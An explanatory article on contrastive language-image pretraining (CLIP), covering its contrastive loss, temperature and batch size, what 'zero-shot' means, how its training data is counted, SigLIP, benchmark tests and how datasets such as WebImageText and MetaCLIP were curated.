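# Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) and how much paired data it needs

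## What CLIP is and how its training data is counted

Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) is a method of training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar numerical representations. The trained networks can then sort pictures into categories using only the categories' names. The method comes from OpenAI, where Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first CLIP models on 400 million pairs, each an image from the internet with its accompanying text. Later models have used billions of pairs. Answers to how much paired data such a model needs vary widely, partly because the experiments differ and partly because researchers count different things.

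### From fixed labels to class names

Before CLIP, an image classifier normally learned to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people had to label examples of every entry by hand. The standard case is ImageNet, a test of 1,000 object classes with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how search engines supplied candidate photographs and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, voted on whether each one showed the intended object. A few votes were enough to confirm a cat, but a Burmese cat needed perhaps five. The labels are good (a check of 1,500 test images found five errors), but they took a great deal of work. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model, more than 25,000 workers labelled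 the 14 million images, in 22,000 categories, of the larger collection from which the test was drawn.

A network trained on the 1,000 classes can name only those classes. To make it recognise something new, an engineer has to collect and label more images, attach a new output layer and train again. Hashtags and other automatic labels had already removed some of this work, and some systems had trained on billions of images that way. But those systems also predicted from fixed lists, one of 1,000 classes and another of 18,291. Captions aren't limited to a fixed list, and people already write them for other reasons.

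CLIP's two networks are encoders, which means that each turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The text encoder is a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. The image encoder is either a ResNet, a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, the letter gives the size of the network (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. Smaller patches require more computation because each image is cut into more of them.

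An embedding is the vector that an encoder produces. CLIP's image and text embeddings have the same number of dimensions, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence as two points in the same space. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning; only the closeness between embeddings matters. Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

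Cosine similarity is the measure of closeness. For an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $u$ it is

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{v^\top u}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This one number is the only place where image and text meet inside a CLIP model, so a user can compute embeddings once, store them, and compare them later at almost no cost.

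CLIP can therefore classify images from class names alone. To tell dogs from cats, the user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding $c_j$. With all embeddings scaled to length one, the image $x$ is assigned to the class whose embedding is closest to the image embedding $\phi(x)$, so $\hat{y} = \arg\max_j \phi(x)^\top c_j$. A new task needs a new list of names but no new images. However, CLIP always picks a class from the list, even when none fits.

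### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, a term that used to have a stricter meaning. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied the case where the training and test classes do not overlap. Their system learned attributes such as colour and shape from some classes, then used written lists of attributes to recognise others. To test it, they assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, argued that a test is not zero-shot if the network that extracts image features was trained on the test classes, and they criticised some published results for this flaw.

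CLIP does not meet that standard. Its 400 million pairs surely include many pictures of dogs captioned as dogs, and OpenAI gathered them with a query list that covered WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes. Radford and colleagues say they use "zero-shot" more broadly, to mean generalisation to *datasets* on which the model did not train. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet therefore means accuracy without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that even this looser claim needs qualifying, because during development they repeatedly checked results on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples that would not be available in a true zero-shot situation.

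*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) groups test concepts by how often they occur in the pretraining pairs. It reports much lower average accuracy on concepts that never occur than on the others, especially the very frequent ones. A CLIP model's zero-shot score therefore depends partly on what its pairs contain, and the number of pairs alone cannot predict it.

### Unique pairs, samples seen, candidate pool and compute

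The number of unique pairs, or dataset size, is how many different pairs the training set holds. The number of samples seen is how many pairs the model processes during training, counting every repetition. OpenAI's model made 32 passes over its 400 million pairs:

$$400\text{ million} \times 32 = 12.8\text{ billion samples seen}.$$

People report the amount of data behind CLIP either as 400 million image-text pairs, the size of the dataset, or as 12.8 billion, the number of pairs processed in 32 passes through it, counting repeats.

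A candidate pool is the raw collection from which a training set is selected. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) argue in *DataComp* that the pool is the true limit on data, because whoever filters it chooses the size of the final set. Their benchmark fixes the pool and the number of samples seen in training, and participants choose which pairs to keep. If training runs for 12.8 billion samples, a team that keeps 6.4 billion pairs goes through them twice, and a team that keeps 3.2 billion goes through them four times. Their own best set, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs selected from a pool of 12.8 billion. That dataset size leaves out the other 11.4 billion pairs, which also had to be downloaded and judged.

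Compute is the amount of arithmetic in training, measured here in multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). It grows with the number of samples seen and the compute needed for each one, which depends on the network. Based on the benchmark's figures, a ViT-L/14 model needs about twelve times as much compute per pair as a ViT-B/32 model. LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes open image-text datasets. The following runs, all from Gadre and colleagues, show how easily the counts get mixed up.

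| Training set | Unique pairs | Samples seen | Image encoder | Compute (MACs) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pairs | 0.4 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 73.1% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | ViT-H/14 | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 78.0% |
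| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 79.2% |

The LAION-400M run scored 72.8% and the LAION-2B run scored 78.0%, but the LAION-2B run also had a larger encoder, more than twice the samples seen and nearly six times the compute. With all of those held fixed, almost six times as many unique pairs raised the score by 0.3 points.

The number of unique pairs also matters. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) includes a CLIP baseline trained on portions of CC12M, a set of about 12 million web pairs, with the same number of training updates each time. The model scored 5.15% on ImageNet when trained on a quarter of the set and 12.37% when trained on all of it. That comparison starts from about 3 million pairs, which is very different from starting from 400 million. To find out whether unique pairs or samples seen limits the model, an experiment has to vary them separately. *Reproducible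 scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) did this with 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion unique pairs and with 3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen.

Even the number of unique pairs can be smaller than a dataset's name suggests. Public datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses, some of which stop working over time. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses copies of CC3M and CC12M archived in 2021. Each is missing about 12% of its pairs, with 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million left in CC3M and 10.9 million of 12.4 million in CC12M.

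### Data that enters through another model

A method can train on few pairs and still depend on many if it uses a model that was trained on a large dataset. The clearest case is a filter that selects the training pairs, which is often itself a CLIP model. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) calls the data used to train the filter the "filter dataset" and the data the filter keeps the "induced dataset".

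*HyperCLIP* (2024) used roughly 100 million unique pairs for training, selected by a filtering network that had itself learned from paired data. That network started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, as *Filter Like You Test* (2025) records, and CLIP had been trained on 400 million pairs. Its developers then trained it on a private set of 357 million pairs that people had verified, and tuned it on ImageNet and two captioned photo collections, MS-COCO and Flickr30K. All three are also used to test the finished models. The 100 million figure is the correct size of the final training set, but it understates the paired data behind the result.

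A captioner, a model that writes new text for the images, raises the same problem. The training set of *GoldiCLIP* (2026) has 30 million images with model-written captions, compared with 5 to 10 billion images for the leading models SigLIP 2 and PE, but the 30 million doesn't include the data used to train the captioning models. Similarly, when a model is trained to imitate the outputs of an already trained network, called a teacher, the count leaves out the teacher's training data.

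It is debatable how much weight to give the data used to train other models that a CLIP model relies on, such as filters and captioners. A filter contributes little more than a yes or no for each pair, while a captioner writes whole sentences, so adding their training pairs to CLIP's own would overstate some contributions more than others. The training data for OpenAI's original model is unusually easy to count because both encoders started from random weights and OpenAI found the pairs by matching strings of text, without using a vision model.

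### The tests

The most commonly reported result is top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

Several other test sets use all or most of ImageNet's classes but different pictures. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, ImageNet-R has artistic renditions, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions. Researchers call such changes distribution shifts. Radford and colleagues note that a ResNet-101, a conventional classifier, makes five times as many mistakes on a group of seven such sets as on ImageNet's validation images. Cherti and colleagues average over five sets and Gadre and colleagues over six, so average "robustness" figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

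Papers also report averages over many datasets. Cherti and colleagues average over 35 classification datasets. The DataComp average covers 38 tasks, including both classification and retrieval, with images ranging from satellite pictures to slides of cancerous tissue. Averaging over such varied tasks helps avoid favoring a model that does well only on ImageNet's everyday objects, but no principle determines which datasets to include. Radford and colleagues called their main suite of 27 datasets "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and acknowledged that it had developed along with the model.

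Retrieval tests use MS-COCO and Flickr30K, whose photographs have captions written by people. The model receives a caption and ranks all the images by cosine similarity, or receives an image and ranks the captions. Recall at 5 is how often a correct match appears among the top five. Models with similar classification accuracy can differ sharply in retrieval. Cherti and colleagues compared OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with one of their own trained on LAION-2B (a different run from the one in the table above). On ImageNet the two scored almost the same, 75.5% and 75.2%. When finding MS-COCO images from captions, OpenAI's model had a recall at 5 of 61.1%, compared with 71.1% for theirs.

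Some papers instead use a linear probe, where they freeze the image encoder and train a simple classifier on its embeddings with labelled examples. This measures how good the embeddings are, but it needs labels, so the result is not directly comparable with a zero-shot score. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a similar warning about tables that compare zero-shot CLIP with conventionally trained ResNets. Such tables compare whole systems that differ in both data and type of supervision, so they cannot show which factor caused the difference in results.

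### Before CLIP

Learning about images from the text around them is an older idea than CLIP, but the early results were weak. *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data* (Li, Jabri and colleagues, 2016) trained a network on 30 million Flickr photographs with English comments to predict which of 142,806 words and short phrases went with each picture. Training made ten passes over the data, or about 300 million samples seen. The model classified only 11.5% of ImageNet images correctly from class names, even though its starting weights had been trained on ImageNet's labels.

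*VirTex* (Desai and Johnson, 2020) trained a network to write captions word by word, using 118,000 MS-COCO images with five captions each. This was less than a three-thousandth of the number of images CLIP used. Training went over the images about 1,080 times, for a total of about 128 million samples seen, a hundredth of CLIP's total. A linear probe trained on the network's features with ImageNet's labels reached 53.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

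Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced ConVIRT in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020). It used a contrastive loss to match X-rays with radiologists' reports. They trained one model on 217,000 chest pairs and another on 48,000 bone pairs, with a text encoder pretrained on clinical notes. On four medical tasks, ConVIRT matched or outperformed a network pretrained on ImageNet with only a tenth as much labelled data. Radford and colleagues describe this generation of work as training on one to two hundred thousand images, but for ConVIRT that figure is closer to the number of pairs, since a chest pair held 1.7 images on average.

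CLIP's creators describe it as a simplified ConVIRT trained from scratch on much more data. Its best model raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to 76.2%, from the 11.5% that Li and colleagues had reached, but the larger number of pairs does not explain the whole gain. Radford and colleagues also trained a small CLIP model on the same Flickr collection that Li and colleagues had used, without starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights as the earlier work had, and it matched the 11.5% within a day on a single graphics processor.

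## How CLIP is trained and used as a classifier

CLIP is trained on batches of images and captions to predict which caption came with which image. It does not have to write captions. Its ability to classify images from class names comes entirely from this matching task.

### One training step

Each step starts with $N$ image-text pairs. The two encoders produce a vector of features for every image and every caption. Image and text features may differ in length, so each side has a linear projection, a learned matrix that maps its features into the shared space. Dividing every projected vector by its own length gives the image embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_N$ and the text embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_N$. Because these all have length one, cosine similarity is just a dot product, and a single matrix multiplication produces every similarity in the batch:

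$$s_{ij} = v_i^\top u_j .$$

The result is an $N \times N$ table. Row $i$ compares image $i$ with all the captions, and column $j$ compares caption $j$ with all the images. The $N$ diagonal entries are for the true pairs, and the other $N^2-N$ are for mismatched pairs.

Each row works like a multiple-choice question with $N$ possible answers. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities: it divides each one by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the total for the row. The loss for the row is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the right caption. This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It is zero if the right caption gets all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The columns go through the same procedure, with the caption as the question and the images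 as the answers. Averaging both directions over the batch gives CLIP's contrastive loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The training program then adjusts both encoders, both projections and the temperature to make $L$ slightly smaller, and moves on to the next batch. Radford and colleagues trace this loss to 2016 work on metric learning, to a 2018 paper that made it popular under the name InfoNCE, and to ConVIRT, the X-ray system that CLIP simplifies.

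Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the first image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the three captions, the first being its own. At a temperature of 0.07, the divided values are 4.29, 2.86 and 1.43, and their exponentials are about 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2. The right caption therefore gets a probability of

$$\frac{72.7}{72.7+17.4+4.2} \approx 0.77,$$

and the loss for this row is $-\ln 0.77 \approx 0.26$. The other two captions get about 0.18 and 0.04. Those numbers also determine how the step changes the model, because the loss pushes each wrong caption away from the image in proportion to its probability. Here the second caption takes about 81% of the push and the third only 19%. Most of the learning comes from captions that the model nearly confuses with the right one.

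For each image, the loss treats every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong. If a batch contains two beach photographs, both captioned "sunset at the beach", training pushes each image away from the other's caption, even though that caption describes it accurately.

### Temperature and batch size

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range to feed directly into a softmax. At a temperature of 1, the three captions in the example would get probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, barely better than guessing. At 0.01, the right caption would get 0.99995 and the loss would be close to zero. A low temperature also increases the loss for mistakes. If the first two similarities were swapped, so that a wrong caption scored 0.30 and the right one 0.20, the loss would be about 1.7 at a temperature of 0.07 and about 10 at 0.01.

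OpenAI made the temperature $\tau$ a learned parameter to avoid tuning it by hand. It started at 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to prevent training from becoming unstable. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports a final temperature of 0.01 for both the ViT-B/32 and the ViT-L/14, so the multiplier ended at the cap.

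Such a low temperature is useful partly because OpenAI's batches were large, with 32,768 pairs each. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the other 32,767. At a temperature of 0.07, the wrong captions together get nearly 1,900 times as much probability as the right one. At 0.01, the right caption gets 99.99% of the probability.

A batch of 32,768 pairs gives about 1.07 billion similarities per step. With 12.8 billion samples seen, the training run takes 390,625 steps. The batches are this large because having more captions makes it harder to pick the right one for each image. If a batch has only three captions, the one for a photograph of a beagle is probably the only one about a dog. A batch of 32,768 will include other captions about dogs and perhaps some about beagles.

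*DisCo-CLIP* (2023), which introduces a way to spread the loss computation over several graphics processors (GPUs), also tests how batch size affects accuracy. Every run trained a model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder for 16 passes over 100 million pairs from LAION-2B. ImageNet accuracy was 48.8% with batches of 8,192 pairs, 51.0% with 16,384, 51.6% with 32,768, and 51.9% with 65,536. Each doubling halved the number of updates, because the number of samples seen stayed the same, but accuracy still rose, though by less each time.

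Large batches suit long training runs. With batches of 32,768 pairs, a run of 1.28 million samples would make only 39 updates. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) searched for good settings at many scales. Their best CLIP runs used batches ranging from 512 pairs at 1.28 million samples seen to about 91,000 pairs at 3 billion. A small training set therefore needs a different training recipe from OpenAI's, and an experiment that keeps the large batches may make small datasets look worse than they are.

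### The encoders, the starting weights and the hardware

OpenAI trained eight models, five with ResNet image encoders and three with Vision Transformers. The base text encoder was a 12-layer Transformer with 63 million parameters. It takes lower-case text split into at most 76 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, and its output at an end-of-text token represents the whole caption. Radford and colleagues found that accuracy depended less on the text encoder's capacity than on the image encoder's. For larger ResNet models, they increased the image encoder's depth, width and input resolution, but only the text encoder's width.

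Radford and colleagues simplified ConVIRT in several ways. They started from random weights, whereas ConVIRT had used pretrained networks for both images and text. They dropped an extra non-linear layer between each encoder and the shared space, having seen no difference in training efficiency without it. They also dropped ConVIRT's random choice of one sentence from each text, since many web captions are only one sentence long. The only alteration they made to the images was a random square crop. Many systems distort their training images much more heavily so that the network cannot memorise them. Radford and colleagues considered overfitting a minor concern with 400 million pairs, but that reasoning does not apply to a set of one million.

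The largest ResNet took 18 days to train on 592 V100 GPUs, and the ViT-L/14 took 12 days on 256 of them, less than a third as many GPU-days. OpenAI estimates that the Vision Transformers are about three times as compute-efficient as the ResNets. It also trained the ViT-L/14 for one extra pass over the data at a resolution of 336 pixels, and this version performed best.

Later hardware has made such runs quicker. Gadre and colleagues took 81 hours on 512 A100 GPUs to train a ViT-L/14 with the same number of samples seen. That is about 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 74,000 on OpenAI's older chips. Smaller models need far less compute. The *DisCo-CLIP* run with batches of 32,768 took about two days on eight A100s, although it covered only 1.6 billion samples.

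### Why OpenAI dropped caption prediction

Before settling on matching, OpenAI tried an approach like VirTex, training a ResNet-50 image encoder and a Transformer together to predict each caption word by word. The Transformer used twice as much compute as the image encoder. The model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler baseline that predicted only a bag of words, which is the words in a caption without their order.

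Both methods try to predict the exact words that accompany an image. Radford and colleagues thought this needlessly hard, because many different descriptions and comments can appear beside the same picture. A photograph of a harbour might have the caption "fishing boats at dawn" or "our last morning in Lisbon". If a model has to predict either caption word by word, much of its training goes toward details that the picture doesn't determine. A model that chooses between captions only has to find the most likely one. When the team kept the bag-of-words encoding of the text but replaced the prediction task with the contrastive loss, learning became another four times more efficient, which made the contrastive version about twelve times as efficient as the original captioning model.

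These early experiments used small models, but more recent evidence suggests that caption prediction still performs worse than contrastive training at a larger scale, at least for zero-shot classification. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a model called Cap, which only predicts captions, on the same 1.4 billion pairs as their CLIP models, and it did worse than CLIP on ImageNet. Part of the gap comes from how Cap classifies images. It has no shared space in which to compare image and text embeddings, so it has to compute how probable each class name is as a caption for the image, which is slower and, in their tests, less accurate. Adding a captioning loss to the contrastive loss, however, did help their larger models.

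### Replacing the softmax with yes-or-no questions

The softmax makes every probability depend on a whole row or column of the similarity table. When a batch is spread over many chips, they all have to exchange embeddings, and the full table takes up memory that grows with the square of the batch size. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed this dependence. Their method, SigLIP, asks a separate question about each of the $N^2$ combinations: do this image and this text belong together? The loss is

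$$L_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one. The multiplier $t$ does the job of $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned bias that raises or lowers all the answers together.

The bias term is included because nearly all the image-text combinations in a batch are mismatched. A batch of about 16,000 pairs contains 268 million mismatched combinations. Zhai and colleagues start training with $t=10$ and $b=-10$, which gives an image and a text with zero similarity a probability of about 0.000045 of being a true pair. This is close to the actual share of true pairs in a batch of 32,768, which is 0.000031, so the model doesn't need large corrections early in training. In a short test run, this setting gave 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.0% without a bias term and 53.7%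 when training started with $b=0$ and $t=1$.

Because each term of the sum can be computed separately, a chip can compute its own small block of the table, pass its text embeddings to a neighbour, and add up the results without storing the whole table. On four Google TPU-v4 chips, a base-sized SigLIP model could fit batches of 4,096 pairs, twice as many as the corresponding softmax model.

Zhai and colleagues used this saving to test how large a batch is useful. They compared the two losses on the same web data, and the sigmoid loss did better with batches smaller than about 32,000 pairs, though the gap shrank as batches grew. SigLIP did best at about 32,000. The softmax loss did best at about 98,000, but its peak performance was slightly lower. Both got worse at 307,000. In a related set-up with an already trained image encoder, they tried batches of up to one million pairs and gained very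 little beyond 32,000.

They also tested which comparisons are useful by ignoring most of the mismatched combinations in each batch and varying which ones they kept. Keeping only the hardest almost preserved accuracy, keeping a random selection did worse, and keeping only the easiest did not work at all. This fits the softmax example, where the nearest wrong caption received most of the push.

The released SigLIP models score well above OpenAI's CLIP models. With a large image encoder and 256 patches per image, SigLIP reached 80.5% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model. But SigLIP had processed 40 billion samples from WebLI, a private Google dataset, so this comparison doesn't show that its loss caused the five-point gap. To compare the two methods on the same data, Nezhurina and colleagues trained SigLIP and CLIP models of various sizes on DataComp's 1.4 billion pairs and fitted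 curves relating ImageNet error to compute. SigLIP improved with scale about as fast as CLIP, or slightly more slowly. Their estimates become quite uncertain at larger scales, so either method could still have a small advantage.

Different batch sizes could explain some of the disagreement between the two papers. Zhai and colleagues found the clearest gain from the sigmoid loss with small batches. Nezhurina and colleagues used batches of up to about 91,000 in their largest CLIP runs, and the earlier results suggest the loss makes little difference at that size. The sigmoid loss is a good choice for someone with few chips, but the controlled comparison shows no sign that it reduces the number of pairs a model needs.

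### From class names to a linear classifier

After training, class names take the place of captions. If $c_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th of $K$ names, the probability of that class for an image with embedding $v$ is

$$p(k \mid v) = \frac{e^{c_k^\top v/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{c_m^\top v/\tau}} .$$

This is the same softmax as in a training row, with $K$ class names instead of $N$ captions. It also has the form of a linear classifier, in which each class has a list of weights and its score is the weighted sum of the image's features. Engineers normally fit those weights to labelled examples, but CLIP's text encoder produces them from words. For ImageNet and a ViT-L/14, the classifier is a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns.

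Radford and colleagues point out that each training batch is in effect a new classification test with 32,768 classes, each with one example image and a written description in place of a label.

Bare class names make poor captions because web images seldom come with just one word of text, and a single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. In a set of pet photographs, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but a text encoder given only that word may produce an embedding closer to that of an athlete. Putting the name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. On specialised tests, it also helped to describe the kind of image, for example by adding "a type of pet" after the name of a breed or "a satellite photo of" before a kind of terrain.

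Radford and colleagues gained another 3.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet by using many templates at once, which is called ensembling. For each class, they embedded 80 phrases, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small ...", and averaged the embeddings. The text encoder has to process 80,000 phrases instead of 1,000, but only once, and classifying an image afterwards takes no more compute than before. Across 36 datasets, templates and ensembling together raised accuracy by almost five points on average, about as much as quadrupling the model's compute. Two papers that use different templates can therefore report zero-shot accuracies that differ by several points for reasons unrelated to training data.

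The choice of classes also affects the results, because the probabilities always add up to one over the list the user supplies. OpenAI tested a list that combined race labels with a few degrading terms such as "criminal" and "animal". The model put about 32% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under into the degrading categories. When "child" was added to the list, the figure fell to about 9%.

### What the first models achieved

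OpenAI's best CLIP model, the ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, scored 76.2% on ImageNet. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's labelled images. The 75.5% often reported for a ViT-L/14 is the score at the usual 224 pixels.

Radford and colleagues also compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 27 datasets, they fitted a linear probe to the ResNet-50's features using all the labelled training examples. CLIP used none of those labels and did better on 16 of the 27. It was more than 20 points ahead on car models and dishes of food, but more than 10 behind on flower species and aircraft types. It also did badly on satellite images, tumours in lymph tissue and counting objects. A ResNet-50 was a modest baseline by 2021, so these results show that a classifier made from words can compete with an ordinary supervised one, but not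 that it matched the best available.

Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier needs to match CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which is built from class names. They trained the linear classifiers on CLIP's own image embeddings, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class. The median over the datasets was 5.4 images per class. ImageNet needed 16 per class, or 16,000 in total. One dataset needed 184 per class, while on two others a single image per class was enough to beat the zero-shot classifier. Both classifiers use image features learned from the 400 million pairs, so the median measures how much labelling the text encoder saves a user who already has CLIP, not the value of the pairs themselves.

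Labels still help when there are many of them. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with ImageNet's full training set scored almost 10 points higher on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP. But OpenAI found that the classifier did no better than zero-shot CLIP on average across seven other datasets that test robustness, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to ImageNet's images.

CLIP's most informative failure was on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits often used as a beginner's exercise, where it classified only 88% of images correctly. People get 99.75% right, and even logistic regression on the raw pixels does better than CLIP. CLIP could read printed and digitally rendered text well, so Radford and colleagues searched its training data for images resembling MNIST's digits and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix deep networks' tendency to fail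 on unfamiliar kinds of data. It relies on a training set large and varied enough that few kinds of data are unfamiliar.

The CLIP paper acknowledges that CLIP does not address the poor data efficiency of deep learning but instead compensates for it with a source of supervision that can grow to hundreds of millions of examples. A person looking at one image per second would need 405 years to view the 12.8 billion images seen in training, counting repeats. Viewing each of the 400 million different images once would take almost 13 years.

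## Where the image-caption pairs come from

OpenAI collected its own image-text pairs because the three collections that earlier research had mainly used were too small. MS-COCO and Visual Genome had good descriptions written by paid workers, but only about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M had 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but much of its text was useless for this purpose, such as titles that were automatic file names (20160716_113957.JPG) and descriptions that only listed the camera's exposure settings. When Radford and colleagues kept only photographs with a title or description in natural English, 15 million remained, about as many as in the full ImageNet collection.

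The wider web has far more pictures with text. Most later datasets use alt-text, which a web page attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it. Many take it from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008 and releases a new snapshot about monthly. But alt-text is often a file name or a string of search keywords, so dataset builders need a rule for choosing which pairs to keep.

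### OpenAI's 500,000 queries

OpenAI called its 400-million-pair dataset WebImageText. The pairs came from "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet", which the company has not named. OpenAI wrote a list of 500,000 queries and looked for pairs whose text contained one of them. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. OpenAI then added two-word phrases whose words appear together much more often than chance would predict, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any WordNet entries still missing.

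Each query could contribute at most 20,000 pairs. If $n$ pairs match a query, the share it keeps is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{20{,}000}{n}\right).$$

The cap of 20,000 pairs per query cuts a query with a million matches to 2% of them and leaves a query with 5,000 matches unchanged, so the first ends up with four times as many pairs as the second instead of 200 times as many. The cap would have allowed up to 10 billion pairs in total, but the dataset averages 800 pairs per query, so most queries must have been far below the limit.

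OpenAI released its trained models but not the pairs, and its description of how it collected them takes up less than a page.

### MetaCLIP's reconstruction

In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Xu, Xie and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to rebuild the procedure from that description with data from Common Crawl. They called their method MetaCLIP.

Xu and colleagues began with the query list, which contained 251,465 single words, 100,646 two-word phrases, 86,654 WordNet entries and 61,235 article titles. OpenAI had not published its thresholds for phrases and titles, so the team chose values that brought the total to exactly 500,000. They also used page views in place of search volume, which they couldn't obtain.

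They then kept every English pair whose text contained at least one entry from the list. About half of the pairs had no match and were dropped, including many whose text was just a date or an identification number. The remaining 1.6 billion pairs had 5.6 billion matches, an average of 3.5 entries per caption. About 114,000 entries had no matches, while 16,000 entries, 3% of the list, had about 95% of all matches. The word "of" matched 120 million captions and "photo" matched 54 million.

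The last step applies the cap by random selection. An entry $e$ with $n_e$ matches selects each of its captions with probability $p_e = \min(1, 20{,}000/n_e)$, and a pair stays if at least one of its entries selects it:

$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{e}(1 - p_e).$$

A caption that matches only "photo" and "of" has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being kept. If it also contains a word with 5,000 matches, it is certain to be kept. Captions with several specific words are therefore much more likely to be kept. In the code published by Xu and colleagues, roughly 20,000 captions are selected through the word "photo" itself, and other captions containing it can get in through rarer words. The total number of captions containing "photo" can therefore exceed the 20,000 they state.

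This left 400 million pairs, a quarter of the pool. To test these pairs, the team trained ViT-B/32 models on different sets, each for 12.8 billion samples, counting repeats, and compared them with existing models trained on OpenAI's and LAION's pairs.

| Training set | Unique pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Common Crawl, English only | 400 million | 57.4% |
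| Matched to the list, no cap | 400 million | 60.8% |
| Matched to the list, no cap | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| Matched and capped (MetaCLIP) | 400 million | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's pairs | 400 million | 63.4% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 62.9% |

The paper also gives a lower figure, 60.0%, for LAION-400M. The model trained on the whole matched pool scored 3.6 points lower than the one trained on the capped quarter of that pool. The extra 1.2 billion pairs mostly repeated common words, and because the number of samples seen was fixed, they left less training for rarer subjects. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the gap. Caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave almost the same ImageNet score, so the exact cap mattered little.

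ImageNet may overstate how well this method works, because its classes come from WordNet and the query list includes all of WordNet. Averaged over 26 tests, accuracy was only 1.6 points higher with the capped set than with the whole pool. Capping raised accuracy on bird species from 50.8% to 63.4%, but lowered it on car models from 77.0% to 70.7% and on handwritten digits from 58.2% to 41.5%.

A ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs scored 76.2%, compared with 75.5% for one trained on OpenAI's. The datasets differ, but OpenAI's short description was enough to build one that works at least as well.

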